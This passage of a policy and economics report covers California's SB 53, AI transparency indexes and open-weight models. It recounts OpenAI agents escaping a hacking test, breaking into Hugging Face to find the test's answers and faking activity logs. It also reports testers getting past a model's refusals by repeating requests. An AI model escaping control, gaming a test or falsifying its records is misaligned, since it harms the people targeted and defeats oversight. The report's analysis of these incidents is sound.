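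The theory fits the pattern of disclosure better when it includes the costs of disclosing, since disclosing risks can increase a company's liability if someone is later harmed. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which help protect them in court, and 12 published tests of ability, which help sell a model. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more, and businesses have more reason than consumers to look at the disclosures.

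Wan and colleagues put more weight on each company's own choices. In their view, the wide range of scores shows that market conditions neither force companies to be open nor prevent them from being open. This is true of the industry overall, but individual companies face different conditions. IBM can publish its training costs without revealing the methods behind a frontier model, but OpenAI might not be able to.

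The theory predicts that companies that disclose more have better models, but neither index can show whether this is true. The transparency index doesn't measure quality, and the safety index's reviewers rely on companies' disclosures to judge it.

Those reviewers behaved much like the attentive buyers in the theory. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the four lowest overall scores. The institute noted that the governance assessment of the weakest companies depended largely on missing evidence. But the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that absence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Ordinary customers are unlikely to agree on what a company's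 silence means if experts with a file of evidence can't.

Putting the same specific question to every company and publishing the answers can make disclosure more likely. The transparency index led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft, and eight of the 13 companies now do. But participation is voluntary, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

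## California's law requiring frontier developers to disclose

Since 1 January 2026, California has required frontier developers to disclose some of the information that transparency indexes can only request. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on each new model. This makes their previously voluntary promises about catastrophic risk enforceable. But reports of serious incidents go only to the state, and officials decided that the best-known AI accident of 2026 did not have to be reported.

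### Which developers and which risks

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, has two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

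Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

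### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state |
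| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state |

A framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This requirement addresses the unannounced changes that Zhu found.

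Developers can include the report on a new model in its system card. Large developers must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but one that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

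Confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

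Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Apart from these summaries, outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from what developers volunteer and from evaluators they have let in.

These confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or customer can't request them. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. That may show which kinds of accident are common, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers won't learn which of them had the accidents.

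### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against punishment covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

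The law protects employees' disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, which could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers and their contact with METR.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the law, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million each. At its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so penalties for a long breach could total much more than $1 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

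The state also has no routine way of finding breaches. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General's office was still building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

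### The first alleged breach

The developers' first publications under the law looked much like their earlier voluntary ones. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework soon became the subject of a dispute.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had launched without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive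 way to measure such independence.

Under SB 53, this dispute could go to court, whereas before it would have been an argument about a broken promise. The public cannot tell whether anyone is pursuing it, because the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since precise commitments are easier to breach.

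### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test to the outside. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

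On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
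- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Three of the four require actual harm. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt.

The fourth is the only one that might fit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the attack as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation. That reading is probably too broad, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered the exemption arguable and thought materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. They wrote in July, when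 nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A METR report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the incident met the catastrophic risk condition.

Arnold and Llerena objected more broadly that developers have to report an incident only once they have established how serious it was, even though reporting is meant to help the state determine that. The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have more time to report. OpenAI says it learned that its agents were responsible after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

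Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. The public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

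### Enforcement through older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

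The older laws give the state more power than SB 53 does. They can apply to misleading claims and dangerous conduct whether or not an incident was reportable, and they allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53's disclosure rules provide only for a civil penalty, and Bonta appears not to have won one so far.

A developer can also breach SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, even if the resulting incident is not reportable. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project's founder thought the models behind the attack had clearly reached "critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not directly answer the question of whether they had.

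In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover an attack like this one even if no one had proved deception or been injured.

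### Ordinary quality and reliability

SB 53 does little for a customer whose model gets worse. The flattering GPT-4o update and the Claude bugs of 2025 would not have counted as critical safety incidents. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but it decides what counts and explains how in its own framework. The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, not assurances about performance.

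Reports on new models must list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses", a requirement that might apply to deliberate limits. A customer could argue that the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 were such a restriction. Anthropic had described them in its system card, so the argument would matter only if another developer left such limits out of its card. Ordinary consumer protection law is more likely to help a customer whom a developer has misled about quality.

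### Three other ways to check developers

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment beforehand, though an annual audit could easily miss an experiment that lasted a few weeks. Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

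The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. As in California, much of the detail goes only to officials. Signatories must generally use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is hurt. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so unlike California's, they grow with the company.

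The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. The accord provides for outside auditors, which SB 53 does not, but a company that breaks its commitments faces no fine.

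### Other states and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, so it is equally unclear whether either would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and its law takes effect in January 2027.

Federal policy could override all three. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would block state laws on model development for three years. The developer xAI also sued over a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training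 Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to that argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

### Does disclosure favour large firms?

Complying with the law has fixed costs, such as lawyers, security staff and people to write reports, which OpenAI can spread over far more revenue than a newer rival can. The law could therefore discourage competitors and increase dependence on a few developers, even though it is meant to make that dependence safer.

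SB 53's thresholds address most of this. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 116-day training run described above would cost about $70 million, so even the smallest frontier developer is a well-funded company. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to publish a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues from a free-market position that requiring disclosure, rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release, leaves room for experimentation.

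The objection is stronger for a firm that has just passed $500 million, especially if each state adds its own rules. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training would raise costs further, and OpenAI can afford them better than most. Exempting small developers also carries a risk, because their models could be dangerous too. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's preamble, and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that set the thresholds.

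### Does disclosure become paperwork?

A developer could also comply without becoming any safer. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically requires a developer to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and not violate it.

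The best defense of SB 53 is that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while developers design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. But it concedes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

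So far, SB 53 is better at getting developers to make claims than at checking them. A published framework lets a watchdog compare a developer's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the deciding evidence in that case came from tests that OpenAI had designed and run, and the law gave no outsider the right to repeat them.

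## Open-weight models as an alternative supply

Outsiders can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run their own safety tests, so they don't need a legal right to repeat the developer's. A customer can also keep a downloaded model after its developer retires it or a government orders it off the market. But the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about four to eight months, and running an open-weight model takes chips and skilled staff.

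### What a downloaded copy changes

| Test of dependence | What downloadable weights change | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a close substitute? | Several hosts can sell the same model | A host, or its own chips |
| What does switching cost? | Prompts and fine-tuning survive a change of host | New tests when it moves to a different model |
| Can the user detect a drop in quality? | The user has a trusted copy to compare with | Staff who can make the comparison |
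| Who decides when the model goes? | The user | Newer models from someone |

With an open-weight model, the firm that drafts hospital discharge summaries could keep the exact version its clinicians had checked, along with its own fine-tuning, for as long as it liked. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't change or withdraw a model that a customer already runs.

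Open weights replace API fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out in a study of software security. A cheaper model can cost more overall if it produces more false leads for staff to check. Renting eight chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each costs about $175,000 a year, so a firm that spends $50,000 a year on an API would lose money by renting them to run its own model. A firm that spends $1 million a year might save money if eight chips could handle the work.

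The largest models need far more than an office computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. But models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Most customers will therefore rent an open model from a host. They then depend on that host to run the model properly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested hosts of Meta's Llama models and found that some did not. But customers can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted copy and move to another host if they differ. Researchers don't always need their own chips either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes public facilities in the United States and Europe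 that let researchers study the internal states of widely used open models for free.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and its developer doesn't have to release the weights of a successor. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Companies that had built on Llama kept the models they had, but needed another developer's models to stay up to date.

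### Prices since DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes a 17% fall in Nvidia's shares between 24 and 27 January to investors' fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. That fear proved wrong at least over the following year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion.

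R1 is now mainly of historical interest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the programming tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

The newer models are not always as cheap as R1 was. Taboga compared list prices in July 2026 with the cost of running each model through the Intelligence Index, a set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis:

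| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about twice as many tokens as the median model, so the whole job cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of the six models. The cheapest model in the table was closed, so a low price doesn't require open weights.

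The savings are larger for customers who can accept the abilities of an earlier closed model. AISI compared the costs of open and closed models with similar cybersecurity skill, using tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

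### How far behind the open models are

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| US government, May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

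The US figure comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's estimate is twice Epoch AI's partly because it covers a single model, while Epoch AI tracked the best open model at each point in time. The choice of tests also affects the estimate, since a developer can tune a model to well-known benchmarks.

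It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's cybersecurity estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025. AISI also warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched that jump by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test, found the model significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

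Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while falling further behind in ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If the other leading developers have sped up as much, a four-month lag is now as large a gap in ability as an eight-month lag used to be. Customers with the hardest tasks, such as finding flaws in well-defended software, lose the most from this.

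### What the usage figures show

In July 2026, Akimitsu attributed two-thirds of OpenRouter traffic to Chinese developers. Most of that traffic went to open-weight models, but the figure counts models by country, so it probably includes some closed ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter only in February. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) attributes the shift to price rather than ability.

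Taboga found that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. Open models took most of the growth, but total traffic grew so much that usage of the closed models still rose nearly fortyfold.

OpenRouter is unrepresentative because its users like to switch models, and its figures measure tokens rather than spending. In mid-2025, closed models on the platform cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, if closed models had 23% of the tokens and open models had the rest, closed models would still account for about 70% of the revenue.

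Companies differ widely in how much they use Chinese models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that most of its AI work ran on American ones, though news reports often list it among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models.

Lambert and Brand (2026) studied downloads, modified versions and usage, and found that Chinese open models had passed American ones in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026. Developers had published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen and were adding about 200 a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research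 quotes.

These numbers show that Qwen is a popular base for other people's models, but they are weak evidence about whether it replaces the leading closed ones. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face. Such models are useful for jobs like sorting text, which few customers would give to Claude Fable. One company can also download the same model thousands of times as its servers restart.

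### When openness helps competition

A developer that publishes its weights and tools makes its model easier to use, but may also make a rival's model easier to adopt later. Xu and colleagues modelled this choice with three firms over two periods. An incumbent developer supplies a model to a deployer, which builds an application with it, and in the second period an entrant offers a competing model.

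1. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee per use and a level of openness, η₁. Openness covers everything it publishes that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools.
2. The deployer chooses the quality of its application, Q₁, which costs it cQ₁²/(1 + η₁). It builds a better application when the model is more open, because adapting it is cheaper, or when the fee is lower, because it keeps more of the revenue.
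3. A better application attracts more use, which teaches the deployer how the incumbent's model behaves. In the second period this experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of learning.
4. The deployer can reuse some of what the incumbent published, such as configurations and tools, to adapt the entrant's model. This divides the cost of switching to the entrant by 1 + η₁.
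5. Both developers charge the low fee and are fully open in the second period, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if kQ₁ ≥ η₁. Its experience with the old model must be worth at least as much as the material it can reuse with the new one.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which each use earns the deployer 5, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, *c* is 1, and full openness is 1.5.

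| Learning, k | Strategy | First fee | First openness | Quality, first period | Quality, second period | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent's |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Incumbent's |

When learning is weak, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer, so it opens its model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is stronger, it makes the model less open so that leaving is harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts its fee and makes the model more open again, because heavy use ties the deployer to the model. An open model can therefore be either easy or very hard for a deployer to leave.

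A law requiring full openness helps in the second case, because the deployer can adapt the model more cheaply and then switch. In the third case the law can backfire, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops charging a low fee to win its loyalty. When k is 0.26, first-period quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1, second-period quality rises from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare falls by about 3%.

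In this example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model allows. For lower k, the law either helps or changes nothing. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other models, which deployers can partly control by writing tests and tools that work with any supplier.

The model assumes that competing AI models are equally capable, which isn't true at the frontier. It also assumes that one developer controls both an AI model's openness and the fee for running it. But once weights are public, other hosts can offer the same AI model and undercut a high fee, so its price can't stay far above the cost of renting chips for long. The openness trap is therefore a stronger argument against forcing developers to publish documentation and tools than against forcing them to release weights.

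### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the list later grew to 235 signatories, including OpenAI. He read the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open models on safety grounds, a few weeks after the government had forced Claude Fable 5 off the market.

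The letter argued that open weights strengthen competition, make models easier to adapt, and help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. It also said that relying only on closed models isn't safe either, because attackers can breach or misuse them. The first argument is strong for customers who can run a model or choose among hosts. But many of the signatories would profit from cheaper models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Taboga describes the same pattern in open-source software, where companies that controlled distribution or infrastructure gained when the products around them became free.

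Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies increasingly decide who can work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do. His example was Anthropic's hidden limits in Claude Fable 5. He wrote that the company's mistake was to assume that "the decision was theirs to make."

Konwinski proposed a research commons, an institution that would give scientists from many organisations access to leading models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compared it to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone.

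One weakness of the comparison is that a protocol costs little to maintain once people have agreed on it, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that a commons would not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. That is more plausible for testing and safety research than for training the strongest models. A well-funded commons could help outsiders check models even if it never became a rival supplier.

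### Misuse and missing safeguards

The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users and improve safeguards after release. It cannot do this for copies that other people run, and AISI notes that a developer who releases weights gives up these options permanently. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the same objection to increasingly capable open models.

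Safeguards did little to hinder recent tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a cybersecurity task, AISI's testers usually got it to comply by repeating the request a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped write software for cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, although it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can bypass its safeguards altogether.

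In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could have used the attacks before anyone could update.

The worst publicly known AI break-in of that summer involved closed models, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replied that attackers can change tactics within a week but hospitals can't. Both points hold, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in hours and most hospitals don't.

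AISI treats the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models, before anyone can run similarly capable models without safeguards. If open models caught up completely, customers would have better alternatives, but defenders would have less time to prepare.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models shown to be safe. This would keep most small models available, but it would work only if developers in every leading country followed it.

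Several developers of open-weight models also disclose little about safety. DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Z.ai and Alibaba barely passed. Outsiders can test the weights for dangerous abilities, but they can't see the training data or reliably find behaviour the developer hid. Customers who run a Chinese model locally keep their data away from the developer. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025 without waiting for evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

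### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A customer who switches to open models may come to depend on the companies that distribute the models and make the chips they run on. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has 18 million users. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue by Fortune's (2026) calculation, so Nvidia is paying mostly for Hugging Face's position between model developers and their users.

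Regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to rival hardware, but Nvidia could harm its rivals without banning their chips. If new models on the site worked immediately on Nvidia's chips and took weeks to work well on AMD's, many developers would buy Nvidia's. After the sale, the site will belong to the largest competitor of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reported that these three companies will receive some of the purchase money because they backed Hugging Face's latest funding round.

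Ten civil society organisations asked European authorities to investigate the deal, warning that Europe could replace its dependence on models with dependence on chips, Bologa reported. The EU's top court is due to rule in December on whether the Commission could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, another company too small to trigger a routine review. Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after authorities objected, as The Next Web (2026) noted.

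Users don't depend entirely on Hugging Face, because they can copy open weights to another site. But a new site would also need the tools, discussions and users that make Hugging Face convenient, and many programs download models from Hugging Face automatically.

### Government controls on chips and models

New American and Chinese rules could slow the supply of open models. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

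Moonshot was short of computing power even before the rule. It paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), from The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Companies in Europe or the United States that rely on Kimi would then wait longer for upgrades because of a US government decision.

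On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

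Under either set of rules, people keep the weights they have already downloaded. By contrast, customers lost Fable 5 the same day the US government suspended it. The risk for users of Chinese open models is that the next version arrives late, without downloadable weights or not at all.

### Replacement or price discipline?

Open models have probably helped push prices down. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed competitors cut their prices measurably after each major open release, and that the concentration index for the market in running models fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Prices were falling quickly anyway, so the timing of the cuts doesn't prove that open models caused them. Closed rivals such as Grok 4.5 also put pressure on prices.

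Investors seem to have considered Kimi K3 a bigger threat to similar companies than to the American leaders. In the three days around its release, shares in Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Futures contracts tied to Anthropic fell only 2%. Other news also moved markets that week, including fighting between the United States and Iran, and few people trade the Anthropic futures. But Taboga's explanation is plausible. Customers of the American developers also pay for programming tools, support, security guarantees and a company they can hold responsible when things go wrong, which model weights alone don't provide.

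Open-source software followed a similar course. It took over many servers in the 1990s and 2000s, but most sellers of commercial software stayed in business because many customers still wanted a finished product with support. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert likewise expects open models to keep up with closed ones in some areas but not all.

Open models can already replace closed ones for routine work, and a customer who pays several times as much for a closed model is mostly paying for convenience or assurance. For the most demanding work, open models mainly limit what closed developers can charge, since customers will pay only a limited premium for a lead of four to eight months. Open models are also a fallback if a supplier fails or a government cuts off access, but only for customers who have already tested one on their own tasks and arranged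 somewhere to run it, since many others would be looking for chips at the same time.

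## Safety cooperation among competitors and antitrust law

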